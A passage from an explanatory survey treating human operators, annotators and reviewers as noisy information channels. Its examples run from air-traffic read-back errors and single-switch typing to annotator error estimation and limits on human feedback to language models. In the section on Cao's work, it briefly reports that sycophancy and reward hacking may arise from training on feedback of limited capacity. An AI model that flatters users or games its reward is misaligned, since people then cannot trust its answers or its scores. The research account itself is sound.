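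Researchers at the Volpe Center, a US government transport laboratory, have used recordings of ordinary traffic to measure how well this works. *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) covers flights between airports, and *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1994) covers take-offs and landings. *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) covers the airspace around airports. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) covers en route traffic again, using ten hours of recordings from 2016.

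| Recordings | Instructions | Wrong read-backs | Wrong read-backs not corrected | Uncorrected errors per 10,000 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| En route | 3,576 | 27 (0.8%) | 3 (11%) | 8 |
| Airport towers | 8,444 | 19 (0.2%) | 7 (37%) | 8 |
| Approach and departure | 9,409 | 81 (0.9%) | 32 (40%) | 34 |
| En route, Kansas City | 1,169 | 9 (0.8%) | 2 (22%) | 17 |

Pilots seldom made read-back errors, but controllers let about a third of them through (44 of 136). On THERP's dependence scale, that rate falls between moderate and high. There were too few errors to rank the four settings reliably, especially with only nine at Kansas City.

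The recordings also understate how often pilots mishear, because a pilot who mishears a heading and answers only "roger" leaves no error on the tape. In the approach and departure recordings, pilots read back 60% of instructions in full and 26% in part, and only acknowledged another 5%, with a word such as "roger".

Pilots asked for a repeat 127 times in the same recordings, more often than they read something back wrongly. Such requests take time, but a gap the pilot knows about does less harm than an undetected error. A channel that loses 10% of binary digits and marks the gaps has a capacity of 0.9 bits per digit, while one that flips 10% of them has only 0.53. Cardosi likewise advises pilots to ask when in doubt instead of reading back a guess and relying on the controller to catch it.

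### Long instructions and expected answers

Cardosi and colleagues counted each new piece of information in an instruction, such as a runway number or an altitude, as one element. Pilots incorrectly read back 0.7% of instructions with one element and 3.6% of those with five. If each element independently had a 0.7% chance of error, the expected rate for five elements would be about 3.5%, close to the actual rate. But the expected rate for three elements would be 2.1%, and the actual rate was 0.9%. With six elements, the actual rate fell back to 0.7%.

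The number of elements is therefore a poor measure of information. Approach instructions are long, but a pilot who knows the airport can predict much of them. A surprising instruction of the same length carries more bits and probably causes more errors, but none of these analyses measured entropy. For en route traffic, where instructions come with less warning, Cardosi recommends no more than four elements in an unexpected message. Splitting a long message in two also lets the controller check the read-back of the first part before giving the second.

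Controllers missed 55% of read-back errors in headings and 50% in speeds, but only 24% in radio frequencies and 21% in altitudes. Cardosi and colleagues suggest that controllers catch errors in frequencies and altitudes more easily because they routinely assign the same ones. But controllers can also miss an error because they hear the numbers they expect. One controller assigned a heading of 310 and a speed of 210, and did not notice when the pilot read back a speed of 310 and a heading of 210.

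### Errors that read-back cannot catch

Read-back checks what the pilot says, which may differ from what the pilot does next. One pilot in the approach and departure recordings repeated a radio frequency correctly and then dialled a different one. The mistake was discovered only because the pilot called back to ask for the frequency again.

Read-back also cannot correct an instruction that was wrong from the start. Lennertz and colleagues summarise an earlier analysis of incidents at Kansas City in which controllers lost radio contact with aircraft. In 14% of the cases the controller had given the wrong frequency, which a perfect read-back would only have confirmed, and in 22% the controller had given no frequency change at all.

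When several receivers share a channel, checking the content of a message is not enough, because the wrong receiver may accept it. In the approach and departure recordings, pilot and controller used different call signs in 79 exchanges, and 53% of these discrepancies went uncorrected. Many were probably harmless slips over a number, but in one case a controller told the crew of one aircraft to turn and descend, and the crew of another aircraft from the same airline accepted the instruction.

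The check also takes time. At Kansas City, pilots started replying to a frequency change an average of eight seconds after the controller started giving the instruction. Voices occupied the radio 35% of the time on average and 64% in the busiest hour. The busy periods came with dense traffic and bad weather, when pilots most need to make requests of their own.

In 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration planned to begin sending some en route instructions as text. Eight of the nine read-back errors at Kansas City concerned radio frequencies, which text messages can carry. Pilots cannot mishear a text, and they can reread it. But Lennertz and colleagues point out that pilots can still misread a text, and controllers can send the wrong instruction or send it to the wrong aircraft.

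### Choosing questions from uncertain answers

Read-back checks every instruction in the same way, however likely an error is. A computer that asks questions can do better by concentrating on whatever is still in doubt. The standard model for this is the game of twenty questions. If all the answers are true, any strategy needs at least H questions on average, where H is the entropy of the possible targets. *Twenty (simple) questions* (2016) shows that a good strategy using simple questions needs at most H + 1 on average.

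Bruno Jedynak, Peter Frazier and Raphael Sznitman analysed the game of 20 questions when answers may be wrong. *Collaborative 20 Questions for Target Localization* (2013) describes their aim as minimising the expected entropy left after a given number of questions. If "yes" and "no" answers are equally likely to be wrong, the best question at each step is one that splits the remaining probability in half.

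Suppose a pipeline 1,000 metres long has a leak, and an operator who is wrong 10% of the time answers questions about its position:

1. The computer asks whether the leak is in the first 500 metres. The operator says yes, so the computer assigns that half a probability of 90%.
2. The point with half the probability on each side is now at 278 metres. With error-free answers it would be at 250. The operator says that the leak lies beyond it.
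3. The computer now assigns 10% to the first 278 metres, 72% to the stretch from there to 500, and 18% to the second half of the pipe. It asks next about a point at 401 metres.

The probability of a leak in the second half has risen from 10% to 18%, because the latest answer is also consistent with a leak there. If the first answer was wrong, later answers will gradually overturn it without anyone having to find the mistake.

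Each question removes 0.53 bits of uncertainty on average, which is the operator's capacity. Finding the leak to the nearest metre takes 10 bits, or about 19 questions, plus a few to confirm the result. Repetition is far less efficient, since asking ten fixed questions three times each takes 30 answers and still gives the wrong metre 25% of the time.

*Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (2017) similarly proves that, when people are asked about their preferences, the best question always removes the same expected amount of entropy, whatever the earlier answers were. If several people answer, their capacities add up. *On Decentralized Estimation with Active Queries* (2013) reports that asking them in turn and adapting each question to the last answer removes no more entropy on average than putting the best set of questions to all of them at once.

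These results require errors to be independent and the error rates to be known. A real operator would find the question about 401 metres hard if the leak were at 400 metres and easy if it were at 900. *Collaborative 20 Questions for Target Localization* therefore derives separate bounds for a model of human error. A misunderstanding is worse, because an operator who has confused the two ends of the pipe will keep giving wrong answers, and the computer will assign more and more probability to the wrong place.

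Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2018), in *The entropy of lies*, drop the assumption that errors are random. They allow up to k false answers, in whatever places do the most damage, and find that the best strategy needs roughly

H + k Σ p(x) log₂ log₂ (1/p(x)) questions.

For 1,000 equally likely positions, each permitted false answer adds about 3.3 questions to the initial 10, so a strategy that tolerates two needs about 17. It works whether errors are clustered or scattered, but someone must know the maximum number of false answers, k, in advance. If the operator misunderstands the plant, there may be no useful limit.

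### Feedback from a brain signal

A brain-computer interface reads a person's intention from brain activity, often with many errors. In 2011 Cyrus Omar and colleagues designed one around the same halving rule. Their design orders all possible texts alphabetically along a line and places a marker at the point that splits the probability in half. The user imagines moving the left hand if the intended text comes before the marker and the right hand if it comes after. The computer then updates the probabilities and moves the marker. Omar and colleagues tested it with electrodes on the scalp, for writing text and tracing curves.

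The user only has to compare the intended text with the marker, not learn a code. The computer's display supplies the feedback, much as sight does in Gori and Rioul's model of aimed movement. Shannon proved in 1956 that feedback cannot raise the capacity of a channel with independent errors. But with feedback, a simple rule can approach that capacity, which would otherwise require a long and complicated code.

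Feedback can also change how well a person performs. In *Biased feedback in brain-computer interfaces*, Barbero and Grosse-Wentrup (2010) gave people a false impression of how well they were controlling such an interface. People who could already use it did worse with inaccurate feedback, while those who performed near chance may have done better. The user's confusion matrix therefore depends partly on what the screen shows, so if a computer relies on an error rate from an earlier test, that rate may be wrong.

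An interface that corrects errors well can also produce a good final result from a poor signal. *A Functional Model for Unifying Brain Computer Interface Terminology* recommends reporting how accurately the device detects brain patterns separately from how well the interface corrects errors. Otherwise a researcher cannot tell whether to improve the electrodes or the interface's questions.

### Writing with one switch

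Some people who cannot speak or use their hands communicate through a single switch, operated, for example, by blinking or raising an eyebrow. In the usual scanning system, a computer highlights the rows of an alphabet one at a time until the user clicks, then the letters in that row until the user clicks again. Nel, Kristensson and MacKay (2017) apply the coding theorem to this task in *Modelling Noise-Resilient Single-Switch Scanning Systems*.

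The timing of a click carries information. Suppose the user needs D seconds to react and can time a click to within a slot of g seconds. If the user clicks in each successive slot with probability β, then

rate = h(β)/(βD + g) bits per second.

The numerator is the average information per slot, and the denominator is the average time per slot, including each slot's share of the reaction time. The capacity is the highest rate over all values of β. With D = 1 second and g = 0.2, the best β is 0.22. The user then clicks every 1.9 seconds on average and each click carries 3.4 bits, so the capacity is 1.8 bits per second.

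If the switch registers false clicks or misses real ones a fraction f of the time, the capacity is multiplied by 1 − h(f). A fault rate of 5% reduces it from 1.8 to 1.3 bits per second, and 10% reduces it to 1.0. This factor applies to faults that each flip one binary digit, so it is only approximate for clicks that carry several bits.

Dasher, a program that applies the coding theorem to writing, shows nested boxes of letters, with larger boxes for more likely letters. Users steer towards the text they want, and one click can select several letters or whole words. Dasher's language model reduces English to about 2 bits per character, so 1.8 bits per second would amount to 11 words a minute. With 10% faults, the limit would be just under 6 words a minute. In a pilot study, an expert who did not normally rely on a switch wrote 10 words a minute with one button, using 0.4 clicks per character.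 According to *A Performance Evaluation of Nomon* (2022), no later user study of one-button Dasher was known.

Nomon, another single-switch program, places a small clock beside each letter and likely word. The user clicks when the hand of the chosen clock reaches noon. The program adapts to how early or late the user tends to click, and requires further clicks until one option is probable enough. A selection usually takes about two clicks, and more when the timing is uncertain.

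| System and users | Words per minute |
|---|---|
| Scanning, nine users, mostly with cerebral palsy, own settings | 0.3–2.9 |
| Scanning, same users, settings fitted to them | 1.1–6.5 |
| Scanning, able-bodied beginners after practice | 4.3 |
| Nomon, able-bodied beginners after practice | 5.8 |
| Nomon, eight able-bodied people using a smile or wink | 1.5–2 |
| Nomon, able-bodied expert | about 10 |
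| Dasher with one button, able-bodied expert | 10 |

Adjusting the settings to suit the user raised speeds considerably without any new code. The most important setting was how long the computer highlights each option. If this is too short, the user clicks too late and has to correct errors, and if it is too long, every letter takes longer than necessary. Suggesting whole words also raised the average in that study, from 1.5 to 2.7 words a minute. In an earlier study, however, suggestions slowed down people with spinal injuries who typed with a mouth stick. Suggestions reduce the number of clicks, but this saves little time if the user has to read a list before each one.

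Error rates are harder to compare. Nel and colleagues describe errors with Nomon as rare but give no percentage, and they note that many papers on these systems publish only speeds. They consider a low error rate more important than speed for these users. Their simulations show that false clicks do great damage in scanning systems, because the user must correct the resulting errors with the same unreliable switch. Nomon allows for badly timed clicks but not for false or missing ones.

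Two other designs address such errors more directly. *ColorCode* (2022), a text-entry system with two buttons, treats each click as a binary digit that may flip. In simulations, its designers compared the ratio of clicks needed with and without errors to the capacity 1 − h(f). *User-Adaptive Text Entry for Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (2019) estimates a separate confusion matrix for each user from training data, so the computer can give less weight to signals that user often confuses instead of assuming that all errors are equally likely.

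Many non-speaking people with motor disabilities still communicate at 1 word a minute or less. Nel and colleagues suspect the main reason is noise that designers did not allow for, since most tests use able-bodied people with reliable switches. A switch and its user can add a delay of two seconds or more, compared with about 0.05 seconds for an able-bodied adult at a keyboard.

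## People who label data and judge AI outputs

A computer that combines people's answers needs each person's error rate. The usual way to measure this is to test people on questions with known answers, but machine-learning systems often learn from data for which nobody has the answers. People called annotators label photographs, comments or medical records, and developers train the system on those labels. In the channel model, the annotator is the operator, an item's true category is the signal, and the label is the response.

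### Estimating errors without the answers

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, used patient records to estimate a confusion matrix for each observer, although nobody knew the patients' true condition. According to *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023), the data came from five anaesthetists who rated the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale. One of them rated every patient three times, several weeks apart.

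The model assumes that observers err independently once the true category is fixed. If π(k) is the share of items in category k, and pⱼ(y|k) is the probability that observer j gives such an item the label y, the probability of a set of labels is

p(y₁, y₂, …) = Σ π(k) p₁(y₁|k) p₂(y₂|k) …, summed over all k.

The EM (expectation-maximisation) algorithm finds the values of π and p that make the actual labels most probable:

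1. Guess each item's category. *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) notes that people usually start with a majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and count how often each observer gives each label to each category. The counts give the confusion matrices and the shares π(k).
3. Use these to calculate the probability of each category for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with the probabilities in place of the guesses, until the numbers stop changing.

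Suppose A, B and C each label the same 200 photographs as "cracked" or "sound". For simplicity, assume that the two labels are equally common and that each person mislabels cracked and sound photographs equally often, so a single accuracy figure describes each person's confusion matrix. All three agree on 94 photographs. The other two outvote A on 22, B on 42 and C on 42.

By majority vote, A is right on 178 photographs (89%), and B and C on 158 each (79%). When the others outvote A, the odds that A is right are therefore (0.89/0.11) × (0.21/0.79)², or 0.57 to 1, which is a probability of 36%. The next pass counts A as 36% right on those 22 photographs instead of wrong:

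| Pass | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B and C | Probability that A is right when outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.0% | 79.0% | 36% |
| 2 | 88.0% | 74.6% | 46% |
| 3 | 88.3% | 73.2% | 50.2% |
| 4 | 88.8% | 72.7% | 53% |
| Final | 95% | 70% | 78% |

On the third pass, the algorithm starts to favor A's labels over the majority's. It needs dozens more passes to converge, which fits Dawid and Skene's description of it as "slow but sure". If the final estimates are right, the majority vote mislabels about 22 photographs and A mislabels about 10.

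The information comes from the pattern of agreement. A agrees with each of B and C on 68% of the photographs, but B and C agree with each other on only 58%. If their errors are independent, A must be the best of the three. A mirror-image solution, in which all three are usually wrong, would fit the labels equally well, but starting from a majority vote steers the algorithm away from it.

### When annotators share a mistake

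Now suppose that B and C have read the same misleading instruction and always give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time. A is still right 95% of the time. All three then agree on 68% of the photographs, and B and C outvote A on the rest. On its first pass, the algorithm estimates that B and C are always right and that A, the most accurate annotator, is right only 68% of the time. Further passes don't change these estimates.

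Pullin and colleagues warn that EM often gives probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which are rarely plausible. This is more likely with small samples, and the 60 independent numbers in the anaesthetists' five confusion matrices are estimated from 315 ratings. They therefore start from a weak expectation that each rater is right about 60% of the time, and update it with the data. In their analysis, most of the anaesthetists' errors are one step on the scale, and the true category is nearly certain for 40 of the 45 patients. That certainty also depends on the errors being independent.

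The matrices can reveal biases that a single accuracy figure would hide. Pullin and colleagues also analysed five dentists' readings of X-rays. On 789 teeth, only the fifth dentist saw decay. The model estimates that this dentist was much better at recognising decayed teeth than healthy ones, while the other four were better with healthy teeth.

Researchers now apply the method to AI annotators as well. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) uses it to combine the labels of two language models, starting from 400 human labels. Some outside information is needed because two annotators' labels alone never determine both confusion matrices. In *BayesPath* (2026), one AI model looks at several views of each tissue slide, and the method identifies the model's main mistakes, such as reading heart as muscle, without any correct labels.

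### What a labelling budget can buy

Better estimates of which workers are reliable save money. Lahouti and Hassibi (2016), in *Fundamental Limits of Budget-Fidelity Trade-off in Label Crowdsourcing*, calculated the fewest answers per item that could achieve a given error rate, whatever questions the organiser asks and however a computer combines the answers. They treat the workers as parallel noisy channels, the questions as the code, and combining the answers as decoding. Rate-distortion theory gives how much information the labels must contain, and the workers' capacity gives how much each answer can carry.

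For two equally common categories and yes-or-no questions, the minimum number of answers per item is

(1 − h(e)) / (1 − h(p̄)) if the workers' error rates are unknown, and

(1 − h(e)) / (1 − average of h(p)) if the organiser knows them when combining the answers.

Here e is the error rate the organiser will accept, p is a worker's error rate, p̄ is its average, and h is the entropy of a two-way choice. Suppose half the workers err 10% of the time and half 40%, and the organiser will accept 1% errors:

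| Method | Answers per item |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 19 |
| Theoretical minimum, error rates unknown | 4.9 |
| Theoretical minimum, error rates known | 3.3 |

An organiser who knows the workers' error rates can give more weight to the better workers, which reduces the minimum by a third. An algorithm like Dawid and Skene's has to estimate the error rates from the answers, so it could save at most that much.

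Reaching the minimum also requires codes that spread each question over many items. Lahouti and Hassibi study a simple version in which a worker sees several pictures at once and groups those that belong together. With three pictures and two categories, only four groupings are possible. Asking about each pair separately would allow eight combinations of answers, half of them contradictory, so grouping prevents some errors.

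For this scheme, Lahouti and Hassibi assume that some workers always answer perfectly and the rest guess. If half are perfect, a 1% error rate requires at least 1.8 questions per item when each question has two possible answers, and at least 0.9 when it has four. But a question about more pictures takes more work, and Lahouti and Hassibi suggest as a rule of thumb that its price could rise in proportion to the number of pictures. A person comparing ten pictures at once may also make mistakes they would not make with two, but the assumption of perfect workers rules this out.

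### Feedback to an AI system as a two-stage channel

People also rate or rank the answers of language models, and developers train the models to produce answers that people prefer. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, asks how much such feedback can reveal about what people want. The model has two stages:

U → H → Y.

U is what the person really wants, H is the judgement they form, and Y is the feedback they give. For example, someone may want safe medical advice, judge an answer mainly by how confident it sounds, and have only a thumbs-up button to express that judgement.

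Cao assumes that each stage can carry only a limited amount of information, given the context. By the data-processing inequality, the feedback can then carry no more information about U than the stage with the lower limit. Cao calls this lower limit the total capacity, C, and suggests that forming the judgement is often the stage that sets it. C depends on which wants occur and how often, whereas Shannon's capacity is a maximum over all possible inputs. The same person could therefore have a different C for medical questions than for poems.

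The lower bound on the system's errors comes from Fano's inequality. Suppose there are M equally likely targets, meaning things the person might want. If acting on the wrong target always causes a loss of at least L, then

average loss ≥ L × (1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M),

with C in bits. With 256 targets, a loss of 1 for any mistake and a C of 3 bits, the average loss is at least 50%. Reducing it to 10% would require at least 6.2 bits. With 65,536 targets it would require 13.4.

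The bound is much weaker for rankings. Five answers can be ranked in 120 ways, but two rankings can differ in only one of the ten pairs, so L is 0.1. With 1 bit of feedback, the system must put at least 7% of pairs in the wrong order. With no feedback, the bound rises only to 9%, although a system that guesses gets half of the pairs wrong on average.

The upper bound comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which limits how much worse a trained system can do on new cases than on its training data. With probability 1 − δ,

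average loss ≤ training loss + √((K + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

Here m is the number of training examples, and K measures how far training has moved the system from its starting assumptions. Cao shows that K is on average at most mC plus three other terms, with C now measured in nats (1 bit is 0.69 nats). Those terms account for what the context reveals about the target, what the system memorises about the particular sample, and how well the starting assumptions suit the problem.

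The limit on K guarantees little because it grows with m. Dividing mC by 2m leaves C/2, however many examples there are. If C is 1 bit, the guarantee is no better than the training loss plus 59 percentage points. If C is above 2.9 bits, the guarantee exceeds 100% and is uninformative. K may be much smaller than its limit, but capacity alone does not ensure that. The two bounds apply to the same loss only under matched conditions, which include drawing the training examples from the same artificial set of targets as in the lower bound.

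### Whether more labels help

The lower bound does not depend on m, so Cao concludes that adding labels alone cannot overcome it. Once the useful information reaches its limit, further training fits patterns in the feedback itself. Cao suggests that this may help explain sycophancy, in which a model tells people what they want to hear, and reward hacking, in which it earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

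This conclusion holds when every example has a new target and the system gets one piece of feedback about it. Several answers about the same target can carry more information. In the example with 256 targets, two answers from independent judgements could carry up to 6 bits, which would lower the bound from 50% to 12.5%. But if the second answer only repeats the same judgement, and that judgement contains 3 bits about the target, the bound stays at 50%, because repeating an answer can correct a slip of the finger but can't add information the person failed to notice.

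Developers often use thousands of labels to teach a system one standard, such as what counts as a dangerous answer. Information about that shared standard can accumulate across labels, so the result does not show that more labels are useless in this case. More labels would still not help if they all repeated the same mistake.

Cao did not measure any person's capacity and lists such measurements as a priority for future work. The model includes two places where information can be lost, but without a value for C it cannot be used to predict how often a real system will err.

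### Disagreement that is not noise

All these calculations assume that each item has one correct label. For a photograph of a cracked pipe that is reasonable, but two people may disagree about whether a joke is hateful without either having made a mistake. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, therefore treat labelling as a measurement, as survey researchers treat an answer to a questionnaire. In the version with one shared truth, they write the label that person i gives to item j on occasion t as

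Y = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ.

The true label is μ, and the difficulty of the item is β. Difficulty is large for a sentence like "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", which could mean that either the bird or the cage can talk. The person's lasting tendencies, such as a lack of medical knowledge, are ρ. The last term, σ, covers passing influences such as tiredness.

These sources need different remedies. Rewriting the sentence about the bird would reduce β, training would reduce ρ, and a break might reduce σ. To separate the three sources, a researcher needs several people to label the same items, ideally twice. The second round helps identify σ, which includes changes in one person's answers but not lasting differences between people.

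Chew and colleagues then allow the true label to differ from person to person. Suppose 60% of annotators always call a certain kind of joke offensive, and 40% never do. If the majority defines the truth, the minority's labels all count as errors. But each annotator is consistent, so the disagreement carries information about the annotators, and anyone who knows who gave a label can predict it exactly.

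Chew and colleagues tested the model on labels for whether one sentence follows from another. They found evidence for every source of variation in the model, and they offer a test of whether a shared truth or individual truths fit a task better. This weakens the idea of a single "human error rate" for labelling, but some answers are still better than others. For example, a pathologist who consistently reads heart tissue as muscle is wrong.

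Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues (*Structured Credal Learning*, 2026) treat disagreement between annotators as a separate source of uncertainty instead of averaging it away. When the mix of items stays the same, they measure it by the highest disagreement rate between any two annotators. If three annotators disagree pairwise on 5%, 12% and 15% of items, the measure is 15%. Under their bound, a system trained on one annotator's labels could then do up to 15 percentage points worse when judged by another's, on top of the ordinary error from learning.

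Agreement between annotators can also change with the mix of items. If two annotators disagree about every sarcastic comment but no others, they seem to agree almost perfectly when 5% of the training comments are sarcastic. On a website where 40% of comments are sarcastic, they would disagree on 40%, although neither has changed how they label.

Even expert corrections require a definition of the true label. For subjective tasks, *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) defines it as the label that an agreed procedure for settling disputes would give. In the paper's design, an automated system labels everything, people label a random sample, and experts settle the labels for a random part of that sample. If people label 30% of the sample as hate speech, and the experts' part shows that this is 5 percentage points too high, the corrected estimate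 is 25%.

Their method does not need the annotators' errors to be independent, so it avoids the problem that B and C caused for Dawid and Skene's algorithm. It relies instead on the random selection and on the experts. In simulations and a test based on Wikipedia comments, it reduced the typical error of the estimates by 10 to 17% compared with using only the experts' labels. The corrections are meant for estimating averages and differences between groups, and they do not guarantee that any one comment has the right label.

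### When submissions outgrow reviewers

Many institutions also rely on people to check material that others have written with AI. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, models places such as patent offices, courts and journals, where almost anyone can submit something and a person must answer for the decision. The supervisory load is

W = V × L,

where V is the number of submissions in a period and L is the reviewer time each one needs. Review can be thorough only if W is no more than C, which here means the available reviewer time. Levis's limit F applied to one person's processing in bits, while this limit applies to a whole institution's time.

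Naito cites a surge in patent applications in Japan. The patent office received 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. Trade publications linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. L may also rise if applicants use AI to write longer applications with more claims.

If the load grows by a share g each year and capacity stays fixed, the load exceeds capacity after

ln(C₀/W₀) / ln(1 + g) years,

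where C₀ and W₀ are the initial values. An institution that starts at half its capacity, with a load growing by 30% a year, has 2.6 years. Doubling the number of reviewers adds another 2.6 years, and so does every later doubling. Halving the growth rate to 15% gives the institution 5 years from the start and makes each doubling worth 5 years as well. If the institution adds the same number of reviewers every year, it gains time, but compound growth still overtakes it.

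The number of errors that get through review depends on how reviewers respond to overload. Naito cites evidence that patent examiners with less time per application search less and grant more patents, which are less often valid. If reviewers receive V submissions, a share p of them contain errors, and reviewers detect a share d of those, then Vp(1 − d) faulty submissions get through. Suppose 5% of 1,000 monthly submissions contain errors and reviewers catch 90% of them, so 5 get through. If submissions triple and the detection rate falls to 60%, 60 get through. Even if better AI halves the share of submissions with errors, 30 still get through.

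Naito proposes limiting submissions per verified person and capping the time reviewers spend. Anyone who exceeds the limit, or submits something unusually long or complex, would also have to spend their own verified time for each such submission. Naito uses a compulsory wait at an office to show that this is possible, but does not recommend it as it stands. In simulations, the full design delayed overload by a median of three years compared with only adding reviewers. The advantage mostly disappeared if applicants learned within about six years to get around the measure of complexity. A cap also leaves excess demand waiting in a queue. After ten years, half of all demand still exceeded capacity in the median simulation with the full design, compared with 82% with extra reviewers alone.

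Naito calls the limit an uncalibrated hypothesis and assumed the ranges used in the simulations. The model also excludes work that a machine can check reliably. An institution could estimate its own capacity by comparing reviewers' workloads with their rates of missed defects and later reversals, and by slipping known errors into the queue to see how many they catch.
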